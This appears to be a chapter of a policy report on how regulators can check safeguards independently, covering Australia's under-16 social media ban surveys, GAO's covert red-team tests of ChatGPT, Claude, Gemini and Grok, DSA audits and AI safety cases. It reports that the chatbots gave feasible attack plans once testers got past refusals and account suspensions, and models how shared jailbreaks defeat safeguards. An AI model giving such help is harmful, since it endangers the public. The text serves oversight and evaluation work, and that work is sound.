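To make its own estimate of what a company misses, a regulator needs evidence that the company didn't select. It can ask users what happened to them, or send testers who pose as users. Australia has surveyed users about its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, and eSafety now has several sets of figures that disagree.

### Accounts, children and use

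| Source | What it counted | Who supplied the figures, and when | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Accounts removed or restricted | Platforms, mid-December 2025 | – | 4.7 million |
| Parent survey | Children aged 8 to 15 with an account | 898 parents, January–February 2026 | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Longitudinal study | Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 803 children, March–April 2026 | 52.4% | 42.1% |
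| Longitudinal study | Children aged 10 to 15 who used a platform, with or without an account | Same children | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The platforms' figure, the most impressive-sounding of these, amounts to about four accounts for each young person expected to lose one. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner commenced evaluation of Social Media Minimum Age* reports a preliminary estimate that only about 1.194 million young people would lose accounts. Many children still had an account in March.

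Some of those accounts belonged to children who had never used the service in question. eSafety explains that when a child's login opens several of a company's platforms, the company has to block it from the age-restricted one. By March the platforms had blocked over 300,000 more accounts. These included old accounts the platforms had missed and new ones that children had created or tried to create, so a rise in this number could mean better detection or more children trying to get in.

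Both surveys counted children, but parents reported a fall of 18.4 percentage points, while the longitudinal study, which follows the same families for two years, found a fall of 10.3 points. If the samples were random, the later figures, 31.3% and 42.1%, each have a margin of error of about three points, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

Age explains part of the difference. The parent survey included eight- and nine-year-olds, who presumably have fewer accounts. If none of them had an account, and there were equal numbers of children at each age, the study's 42.1% would become 31.6% for ages 8 to 15, almost exactly what parents reported. But the same adjustment lowers the study's earlier figure from 52.4% to 39.3%, far below the parents' 49.7%. For age alone to explain why parents reported a larger fall, about 43% of all eight- and nine-year-olds would have to have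 lost their accounts within weeks, which is hard to believe.

Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about how many children had accounts before the ban. Parents were answering from memory in January or February, and some may have counted accounts their children had long stopped using. The study had asked its families in November and December 2025. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* notes that the study used the same past-four-weeks measure both times. The study's figures may slightly understate the fall, because platforms had begun removing accounts before the ban took effect on 10 December.

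Parents also don't know everything their children do online, and the ban may have made this worse. eSafety found that parents had become less aware of social media use among some groups of children, particularly girls and those aged 10 to 12. If a child starts hiding an account, a survey of parents will record the account as gone. Children probably give better answers, since the law doesn't punish them for having an account, though some may still not trust a researcher. The result also depends on which children answer. The study enrolled 4,121 young people aged 10 to 16, but the March–April figure for accounts comes from 803.

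The surveys were also about two months apart, long enough for some children to get their accounts back. That would be a sign of adaptation, but the surveys can't establish it because their respondents and questions were different. The later waves of the longitudinal study will be better evidence because they cover the same families.

Use fell much less than account ownership. Assuming every child with an account used it, the share using a platform without an account rose from 33.5% to 39.4%, an increase more than half as large as the fall in account ownership. Some were presumably watching videos without logging in, or using someone else's account. A separate British study, reported in South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026), found that 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds in Australia still used social media three months into the ban. That fits fairly well with eSafety's 81.5%, since the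 children eSafety surveyed were younger on average.

The law only requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" against accounts, so a child watching without an account is not evidence of a breach. But a parent who wants to know whether children have left social media needs figures on use. Neither survey figure measures how many hours children spend there, so a child who goes from three hours a day to ten minutes a week still counts as a user.

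eSafety also has some evidence about harm. In January and February 2026 it saw no notable change, compared with a year earlier, in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts. This is a discouraging sign, though a weak one. Two months is a short period, and many children who are bullied never complain. Before the ban, some people worried that children would stop asking for help for fear of losing their accounts. That would have reduced complaints without reducing harm.

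### Why children kept their accounts

The parent survey is more useful for explaining why children still had accounts than for counting how many did. Among parents whose child still had an account, 66.8% said the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age, so most of these children had kept their accounts without having to get past an age check. Parents could be wrong about this too, but the longitudinal study also found that most children who previously had accounts had kept them or made new ones, mainly because platforms had no effective age checks.

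If a platform checks only a third of its young users, a low removal rate in the survey mostly reflects how few it checked, not how good children are at getting around the safeguard. Circumvention could become more common once platforms check everyone, so a regulator should ask about it separately in every wave of the survey.

Platforms also closed only some of the accounts that disappeared. Among parents whose children had lost at least one account, 43.6% said a platform had closed it, 36.3% said the child had and 26.6% said a parent had (parents could give several reasons). The ban may have prompted families to close accounts, but those closures are not evidence that the platforms' age checks work.

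The figures also differ by platform, so a single national figure would hide a platform that did much worse than the rest. About seven in ten parents whose child had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok said the child still had an account there, compared with 48.5% for YouTube. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the longitudinal study found statistically significant falls in account ownership on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in particular.

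People also described the same result in different ways. MLex (2026) reported on 19 August that Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, cited a 20 percent decrease in account holding when she said that enforcement action was likely. The decrease was 10.3 percentage points from 52.4%, or about a fifth, so "ten percentage points" is also correct but sounds half as large. The companies urged caution about the early data, according to iTnews' *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*. Their caution was reasonable, since eSafety itself considered it too early to judge whether the policy had achieved its aims.

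When eSafety published the study, it promised a second compliance update within weeks and said it still had concerns about the five platforms under investigation. In late October, EconoTimes was still reporting the March–April figures, by then about six months old. Platforms could have changed their checks several times in that period. For an enforcement case, a short monthly survey would be more useful than a very thorough one that takes half a year to reach the public.

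### Repeating the same check

Some platforms let children repeat an age check, so its accuracy on a single try is a poor guide to how many get through. If each try wrongly passes 10% of under-16s and tries are independent, 41% will get through within five tries (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% within ten.

But a child's tries are not independent, because the same face is in front of the camera each time. Suppose one child in ten looks old enough to pass on every attempt and the other nine never pass. Then 10% of children pass whether they get one try or five. A more realistic case might be that a fifth of children have a 42% chance on each try and the rest have a 2% chance. On average, 10% still pass on a single try, but about 26% pass within five.

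The error can also go the other way if children learn from each failure. If a child's chance of passing rises from 10% on the first try to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on the next four, 68% of children get through within five tries. The independence assumption therefore gives neither a best case nor a worst case, so a regulator can't find the true figure by multiplying a laboratory error rate.

The regulator can measure the figure directly. It could recruit 200 fifteen-year-olds, with their parents' consent, and let each of them try to pass the check as many times as the platform allows. If 52 succeeded, the estimate would be 26%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and the regulator wouldn't have to assume that attempts are independent. The platform shouldn't know who the testers are, or it could give them stricter checks than everyone else.

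### Testing chatbots without telling the companies

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four AI chatbots. It posed as an ordinary user of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get each to help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November, reports that all four provided feasible plans.

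GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios, one aimed at mass casualties and the other at economic damage. It selected four platforms from usage statistics and randomly assigned two to each scenario, testing each platform once, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO labelled the platforms A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

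The safeguards responded every time, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. GAO got past them with techniques it described as common, and each plan took less than 12 hours. It then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check whether the plans were viable. GAO withheld the prompts and the dangerous details from its report.

A covert test has an advantage over attack tests that companies arrange, because the company can't prepare for it or treat the testers differently. GAO's testers faced the same account suspensions as everyone else. The test therefore covered detection as well as refusal, at least during the hours it lasted.

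The test also showed that a company's own count can be misleading. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. As Kevin Walsh of GAO recounts in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), its representatives said that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Those categories leave almost no room for harmful answers, so either there were very few or the company counted some as benign. If it takes 300 prompts to produce one attack plan, the attack success rate is 0.3% per prompt and 100% per plan. A company can truthfully report the rate per prompt, even though the public would care about the rate per plan.

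### What four tests can show

GAO needed only one success per platform to prove that a determined user could get past the safeguards, which would have disproved any company's claim to a regulator that this was impossible.

The four results together are some evidence about how often such attempts succeed. If testers like GAO's failed half the time, all four attempts would succeed only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But the results are very weak evidence about any one platform, because a single success could mean either that the safeguard nearly always fails or that GAO was lucky. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and the design could not support a ranking, since each platform had one test and the two scenarios may not have been equally hard. GAO would have needed roughly 40 tests of each safeguard to reliably tell one that fails against half of such attempts from one that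 fails against 80%.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said that a terrorist could get a concrete attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO more cautiously noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff had talked to experts beforehand and presumably knew how to conduct an investigation. A less experienced person might need much longer or give up after the first suspension.

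Nobody carried out the plans, so GAO also had to rely on experts to judge whether they were viable, and a plan judged viable might still have failed as an attack. The experts could have been too generous if they knew that every plan came from a test designed to expose failures. A stronger test would mix the chatbots' plans with others that contain known errors and have the experts judge them all without knowing the source.

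The companies generally pointed to their existing policies and said that models make mistakes or that no technology can stop every misuse. Anthropic added that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. Layering is good practice, but GAO got past every layer that could have kept the information from it. A later layer, such as a report to the police, might still prevent an attack.

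All four companies also said that their products had improved since the tests. This is plausible, since Anthropic, for example, retrained its classifiers twice over the summer. But such statements are much weaker evidence than a failed attempt to repeat the attack. GAO could test the same four platforms again with the same scenarios and some new ones. The new scenarios would show whether a company had only blocked the original prompts.

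### The missing comparison

GAO acknowledged that the information it obtained was not new, but argued that the chatbots made a difference by assembling it into a plan within hours rather than the weeks or months this might otherwise take.

That may well be true, but the four tests don't measure it, because nobody attempted the same plans without a chatbot. A regulator doesn't need that comparison to decide whether a safeguard does what its developer intended. The chatbots refused some of the requests, so the developers evidently wanted to block this kind of help, and they failed. But to estimate how much harm better safeguards would prevent, a regulator has to know what an attacker could do with a search engine and a library.

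GAO could have randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without a chatbot and had experts judge their plans blind. Such an experiment needs many people. If 12 of 20 volunteers with a chatbot and 8 of 20 without one wrote a viable plan, the difference would be 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to +50, so the chatbot might have made no difference. With 200 volunteers in each group and the same percentages, the interval would be about 10 to 30 points. Having 400 people write attack plans would also create a serious security problem, so a harmless task that requires similar skills would be better.

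Time may be easier to measure than success. If volunteers without a chatbot typically took three weeks and those with one took eight hours, even a fairly small experiment would show the difference. Saving time probably matters most to attackers who lack patience or work alone, and less to an organised group that can spend months preparing.

### Buying what a safeguard should stop

The European Commission used a more ordinary kind of covert test, mystery shopping, in its case against Temu, the Chinese-owned online marketplace. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products on the site, including baby toys and small electronics. It also criticised Temu's risk assessment for relying on general information about the industry instead of details about its marketplace. The mystery shopping gave the Commission evidence to compare with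 the company's account of its risks.

GAO's tests showed what a determined person could obtain, because its staff worked to defeat the safeguards. Mystery shoppers make no special effort, so their results are closer to what ordinary customers encounter. Their purchases are also cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times.

To estimate what share of toys on a site are unsafe, a regulator has to choose toys at random, preferably giving popular ones a higher chance of selection, much as prevalence gives more weight to widely viewed posts. If shoppers instead buy 100 toys that already look suspicious and 40 fail a safety test, this doesn't mean that 40% of all toys on the site are unsafe. Targeted purchases do find dangerous sellers faster, and a regulator can use both methods as long as it reports the results separately.

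In 2019 NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, spent €300 on more than 50,000 fake likes, views, comments and followers on several social networks. Four weeks later, about four in five were still online. The centre also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% of these were still active three weeks later.

Researchers can use this kind of test to measure removal without relying on the platform's statistics, because they know which items are fake. They can also calculate how much removal raises the buyer's costs. If platforms delete one fake like in five, a buyer who wants 1,000 lasting likes has to buy 1,250, which costs only a quarter more. Platforms would have to delete 90% of fake likes to raise the cost tenfold.

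The price of a fake account is useful for a similar reason. Suppose a seller spends 10 cents to create each account. If the platform closes half of them before they can be delivered, each account sold costs the seller 20 cents, and if it closes nine in ten, each costs a dollar. Competition between sellers keeps the price near that cost, so a regulator can check prices every month to estimate roughly how much it costs to break the safeguard. Sellers adapt to every change the platform makes, so the price reflects even methods that the regulator has never heard of.

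But prices also depend on factors unrelated to the platform. Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked what sellers charged for the text-message verification that many platforms require for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 for a US phone number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. The difference probably reflects the cost of SIM cards and the rules for registering them far more than any platform's safeguards. Prices may also rise before an election because more people want fake accounts. It is therefore best to compare several platforms in the same country over the same months. If the price doubles for only one of them, fake accounts have probably become harder to create on that platform.

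The regulator also has to pay the people it wants to stop. The sums are small, but a public body would need clear legal authority to make these payments, and once the test ends it should delete any accounts or engagement it bought.

### When covert tests mislead

A covert test can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is if the testers differ from real attackers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in November and December 2025. In 18 scenarios, testers posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Claude usually refused and was the only chatbot that reliably discouraged the testers.

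A few months later, Claude was among the four chatbots that gave GAO a feasible plan. The two results are compatible. GAO's testers set out to circumvent the safeguards, and a chatbot could refuse an openly violent request but still help someone who works around the refusal. The companies may also have changed their models between the tests. A regulator who had seen only one result might have concluded that Claude was safe (from the earlier test) or that its safeguards were no better than those of the other three (from GAO's).

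Testers can also be stronger than real attackers. GAO's staff didn't have to fear arrest, while a real attacker might stop after a series of refusals for fear of being reported to the police. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. GAO could also ask experts whether a plan would work, while an amateur might not notice a mistake that would make it fail. But some real attackers have more time than GAO or know more about weapons.

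Selective publication can mislead regulators even if every test is honest. Suppose a good safeguard fails a particular kind of small covert test one time in ten. If 20 newspapers, campaign groups and universities each run such a test, there is an 88% chance that at least one will find a failure. Those that find one have a story to publish, and the others may not bother. Companies that hire testers, on the other hand, would rather publish the tests that found no failures. A regulator that reads only published results could therefore see mostly the company's best results and its critics' worst.

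GAO avoided part of this problem by choosing the platforms by popularity and assigning the scenarios at random. A regulator could go further by filing a sealed plan for each covert test with a court or another agency, and publishing the outcome even if every attempt failed. The company wouldn't learn of the test in advance, and the regulator couldn't quietly repeat it until it got the result it wanted.

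Covert tests also achieve little if nobody has to act on them. The US Transportation Security Administration sends undercover testers through its own airport checkpoints, and in 2015 it set up a process to deal with the weaknesses they found. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later found that this process had not yet resolved any of them. For an AI safeguard, the regulator could give the company a deadline to fix the weakness and then send in different testers, again without warning.

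## Audits of procedure and written safety arguments

A covert tester can find out that a chatbot gave dangerous help, but not whether anyone at the company noticed or had the authority to act. To learn that, someone has to read the company's records and question its staff. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an outside auditor do this every year. Some AI developers write safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to release, and researchers have proposed that auditors check those too.

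### The yearly audit

Under Article 37 of the Act, each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion isn't "positive", the auditor must recommend specific improvements. The platform then has a month to respond in an "audit implementation report", where it can decline a recommendation if it gives reasons. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove sensitive information.

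These audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Steve Peers's summary of the Digital Services Act.

Nineteen platforms and search engines published the first audits at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* examines how the auditors in all 19 handled risk assessment (Article 34) and the duty to take effective measures (Article 35). Most checked whether the platform had a documented process, had matched each risk with a measure, and had paperwork that met the Act's formal requirements. A platform could pass such a check with a filter that catches one scam in ten, as long as a document lists the filter as its measure against scams.

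The auditors' recommendations were also mostly about paperwork. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. None of the three said that the platform should have assessed a particular feature, a judgment that would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

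Auditors did little testing of their own. Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that when EY checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content, it described inspecting "a submission". Under an earlier German law, testers had sent platforms large numbers of reports and watched what happened. EY also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms, partly because algorithms may not work as intended, which Holznagel points out is a reason to examine them.

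Auditors still seem willing to fail a paying client when the duty is specific enough. According to KPMG, which audits platforms itself, 43% of the audit reports for 2024–25 gave a negative conclusion on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to promptly tell people who report content about the decision and how to challenge it. An auditor can check this by reading a sample of notices and comparing their dates with those of the decisions.

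### Different checks for the same duty

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first audits on three duties that involve algorithms. The comparison shows how much the auditors' methods varied, although it did not cover Article 35.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
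| Show no ads based on profiling to users the platform is reasonably certain are minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Withheld its conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors |
| Target no ads using sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Pointed to a contract that made the data's controller responsible | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

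Some of these checks would miss the simplest evasion, which is lying about one's age. If an auditor accepts the age that users state, a 12-year-old who claims to be 18 counts as an adult, and the platform passes the audit no matter how many children do this.

Solarova and colleagues also found that auditors who admitted they lacked evidence tended to reach less favorable conclusions about the platform than auditors who made claims without showing support. This gives a platform a reason to prefer an auditor who doesn't look closely. The sample is small, and the researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may contain better evidence. The researchers propose that auditors create simulated accounts, such as ones that behave like children's, and record which ads and videos the platform shows them.

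### Withheld conclusions and the X case

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no conclusion on the main duties in Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. They argued that the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

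The argument is weak because an auditor never sees all the evidence and can limit its conclusion to what it has seen. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty under investigation, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. Skipping such duties also removes the outside check where the regulator already suspects a problem.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions even though the Commission had opened a case against X in December 2023, and it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but never produced the document. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up and showing them to fewer people, because X had counted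 it only as a protection and hadn't considered whether it might add to the risk.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, it replaced FTI, the one auditor that had criticised its handling of these risks, with BDO, which belongs to the industry group and could be expected to withhold judgement. Changing auditors isn't wrong in itself. AliExpress also did so, and some EU audit rules require periodic changes to keep companies and their auditors from becoming too close.

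BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the duty to take effective measures. Its overall opinion is "Negative (Qualified)", which it says would have been "positive with comments" without those ten gaps. BDO found no breach in the provisions it examined but left out the most important ones. Someone who saw only the label might wrongly think BDO had found X in breach.

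Withheld conclusions can also make the industry look better. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact by authors from KPMG, reports that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the first two rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These shares and the share of "positive with comments" conclusions add up to 100% in both years, so the figures seem to leave out withheld conclusions. If so, X's change of auditor helped reduce the negative share without any improvement in X's safeguards.

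The BDO audit covered the ten months to 30 June 2025. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the AI chatbot on X, to alter photographs of real children so that the children appeared undressed or in sexualised positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. An auditor could not have found these images during the audit period, but could have asked how X tested Grok's image tools before release and who could switch them off.

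The European Commission has since given one audit of X more force as part of its follow-up to the €120 million fine. Under the plan described in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, an outside auditor must review X's improvements to its advertising records and data access, and X must carry out every recommendation. If the same rule had applied to the yearly audits, X couldn't have ignored FTI's recommendations.

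By 1 December 2026 some companies had published their reports for the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes another dispute involving FTI, which rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument, but the safeguard was still missing a year after FTI's first negative rating. X acknowledged in its own risk assessment that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated them mostly as images people make elsewhere.

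### Could auditors have judged effectiveness?

Auditors can reply that the law doesn't define "effective", and that an accounting firm shouldn't invent a definition. Their contracts reflect this view. EY agreed with Meta that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and BDO's report makes X responsible for "developing benchmarks". The auditor often compares a platform's conduct with the platform's own reading of the law. This at least makes some of those readings public. Facebook, for example, suspends people who "frequently" post illegal content. It takes this to mean seven violations in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours.

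The regulators have given auditors little help. The Act requires the European Board for Digital Services, where the Commission and national regulators work together, to publish best practices every year. In its second report (European Board for Digital Services, 2026), the board again declined to call any measure a best practice, or even a good one, because it considered the law too new. It warned that platforms may widely adopt a measure because it is cheap, and that offering people tools to limit their screen time doesn't show that the tools work.

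Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, criticised the Board's first report for listing measures without considering whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective. The second report largely has the same gap. One advantage of the Board's caution is that a platform can't defend a useless measure by pointing to an official list. But it also means that platforms wait for regulators to define good practice, while regulators wait for evidence that platforms haven't published. After the second round, the European Partnership for Democracy, a civil society network, found in *The Digital Services Act* that outsiders still lacked the data to check whether platforms' measures worked.

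The auditors' defence is only partly convincing. Holznagel notes that the EU's detailed audit rules require auditors to analyse whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", although most of the surrounding provisions concern process. FTI also showed that an auditor can apply vague wording. It ran standard readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language, and disclosed its benchmark.

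An auditor can measure how well a safeguard works without having a pass mark. If it submits 200 fake scam ads to a platform and 60 get through, it can report that the platform missed 30%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and leave the Commission to decide whether that is acceptable. Without a legal benchmark, auditors have good reason not to set their own pass marks, but they should still test. If the Commission worries that each audit firm would test differently, it can prescribe a few tests for all of them to run.

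### A safety case, step by step

Engineers write safety cases for safety-critical systems. A safety case is more demanding than a list of procedures because it has to reach a conclusion about risk. For an AI safeguard, the developer's argument starts with a particular threat, moves to the effort an attacker would need and then to test results, and ends with the risk that remains.

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help amateurs carry out ransomware attacks, which lock an organisation's files until it pays. Before testing, the company decides to release the model only if doing so would lead to no more than ten additional successful attacks a year. All the numbers here are invented.

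| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1,000 amateurs a year will try to use the model for ransomware, and with its full help 100 would succeed | Police data and trials with volunteers |
| Required effort | If getting past the safeguard takes 30 hours, no more than 100 of the 1,000 will persist | Interviews, and records of when blocked users give up |
| Test result | Testers with similar skills need 60 hours on average | An adaptive test |
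| Residual risk | At 60 hours only 50 amateurs persist, and five of them succeed | Calculation from the other steps |

The effort requirement comes from the limit of ten attacks. One amateur in ten succeeds with the model's full help, so the safeguard has to stop all but 100 amateurs from getting that help. The company estimates that a safeguard that takes 30 hours to bypass would do this. Its own safeguard takes 60 hours, and the expected number of attacks is five, which is within the limit.

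An outsider can challenge each claim separately. If 200 amateurs would persist for 60 hours instead of 50, the model predicts 20 attacks a year and the case fails, even though the test result is the same. The estimate of how many people give up therefore matters as much as the attack test, and it probably rests on much weaker evidence.

### Where an adaptive adversary breaks the argument

The calculation assumes that every amateur must find a jailbreak alone. Once one of them posts a working jailbreak online, the others need minutes instead of 60 hours, and attacks rise to the unprotected rate of 100 a year until the company blocks that jailbreak.

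If this happens twice a year and the company takes two weeks to block each jailbreak, the safeguard is useless for four weeks. Those weeks produce about eight attacks and the rest of the year about five, for a total of roughly 12, which is over the limit. If the company blocks each jailbreak within two days, the total is about six. Whether the safeguard passes therefore depends on how quickly staff respond as well as on its test result.

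Even this is too optimistic, because attackers also respond to news of jailbreaks. Amateurs who gave up in March may come back when they hear about a jailbreak in June, so more people than usual will try while the safeguard is down.

A safety case can also overstate protection by assuming that different safeguards fail independently. If a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and account monitoring misses 10%, the company might multiply the two rates and claim that only 0.5% get past both. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to fool the filter has probably also made it look harmless to the monitoring system, so the true figure could be close to 5%.

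Attackers can also use a route that the safety case doesn't cover. If the company analysed only its chatbot but also sells the model through a coding tool with weaker filters, attackers will switch to the tool. They might also steal the model and run it without any safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the example of theft in *Frontier AI Auditing* to argue that auditors should examine the whole company and not just one product.

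The company that writes the safety argument usually wants to release the model. If the estimated risk is slightly above the limit, the company can lower its estimate of the number of attackers from, say, 1,000 to 700 and give a plausible reason. Fixing the limit and the main assumptions before the tests makes this harder. An outsider whose job is to find the weakest step in the argument would help more, but would need access to the evidence.

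### What access auditors would need

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. The dates are Brundage and colleagues' estimates from January 2026, and all except the first depend on further investment.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
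| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings, safety cases, records of release decisions and past incidents | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Any system or decision, including training data and internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 |
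| 4: very high | Continuous | Computer hardware and buildings as well, with unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at the first level largely accept the company's statements and would not detect deliberate concealment. Auditors at the second level repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Only the fourth level is meant to rule out serious deception. The authors recommend the first level for leading AI developers in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

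The second level seems like the minimum for misuse safeguards. The ransomware case depends on how quickly the company blocks jailbreaks, and an auditor can't check that without incident records.

In current practice, outside evaluators can have too little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access, from asking the model questions to examining its internal workings and retraining it. They treat time separately, because even complete access isn't much help to evaluators who have too little time.

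Companies have legitimate objections to giving outsiders this much access. An auditor who has studied a filter knows where it is weak, and a version of the model without safeguards is dangerous if malicious people get it. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry trade secrets from one to another. Charnock and colleagues propose temporary accounts, logs of everything an auditor opens, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. Other industries already use such precautions, so the need for secrecy justifies controlling access but not refusing it.

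Access won't help much if the company can replace an auditor it dislikes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable firm. They also propose a body to oversee auditors and urge research into other ways to pay them. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from such a regime, but the X case supports their concern. A simple additional rule would require a company to get the regulator's approval before replacing an auditor that has given a negative opinion.

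### What the records can show

An audit of procedure can answer some questions better than an attack test can, such as whether staff review the alerts from a company's monitoring system. An auditor could draw 100 alerts at random and check how many a person opened, how soon, and what that person did. If staff never opened 70 of them, the company can't count its monitoring as much of a safeguard. An audit of procedure can't, however, establish that a filter will stop a skilled attacker.

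Auditing a company's logs works particularly well after a covert test, because the testers know exactly when they sent each harmful request and the auditor can search the logs for those times. The company needs a better detector if the system raised no alert, and more staff or fewer false alarms if it raised an alert that nobody read.

Auditors can also use records to measure how quickly fixes reach customers. They should count from the first report of a jailbreak until the fix works everywhere the company offers the model. They should look at the slowest cases as well as the typical one, because attackers will use whichever jailbreaks still work. Suppose a company fixes 18 of 20 reported jailbreaks in two days each and the other two in 60 days each. The median is two days, but the two slow fixes account for 120 of the 156 total days that known jailbreaks remained usable.

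Finally, an auditor can find out who has the power to stop a release. A company's policy may give this power to its head of safety, but the policy alone is poor evidence. If no one has ever used the power, every release may have been safe, or staff may know that the chief executive would overrule an objection. The auditor should find releases where a safety test failed or finished late, read the messages from that week and interview the people involved. If the head of safety asked for a delay three times and the company launched on schedule each time, the regulator has strong evidence that the head of safety can't stop a release in practice.

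## When evidence expires and what should renew it

An audit or attack test of a model released in March is weak evidence about the model the company sells in September. Evidence about a safeguard goes out of date when the company changes the system, when attackers learn something new, or when the system becomes able to do more harm. A regulator that knows which of these has happened can often renew one piece of evidence instead of starting again.

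### Why evidence goes out of date

A test result describes one version of a system with particular settings. FAR.AI's clean biology result for Claude Fable 5, for example, was out of date by the end of August 2026, because Anthropic had loosened the filter. A new access route can also make a result out of date. If a model could only chat in January and can run code by June, the January test didn't cover everything an attacker can now try.

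*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the setting matters. The researchers took 1,188 questions from public safety benchmarks, reworded them, and also placed them in simulated jobs with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. Scoring each question by its worst result instead of its average lowered the safety scores of 18 models by 14 to 37 points. Some fall is inevitable, since the lowest of several scores can't be above their average, but a 37-point drop means a model's good average hid many bad answers.

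A new version of a model may also have been trained on the test questions. For this reason, Emmerson and colleagues left answers to the original public questions out of their final scores. Rewriting the questions solves this problem but can change what they test. A person who checked a sample of the rewritten questions judged that only 83% still tested the same harm. If a model's score changes after a tester rewrites the questions, part of the change may be due to the new questions.

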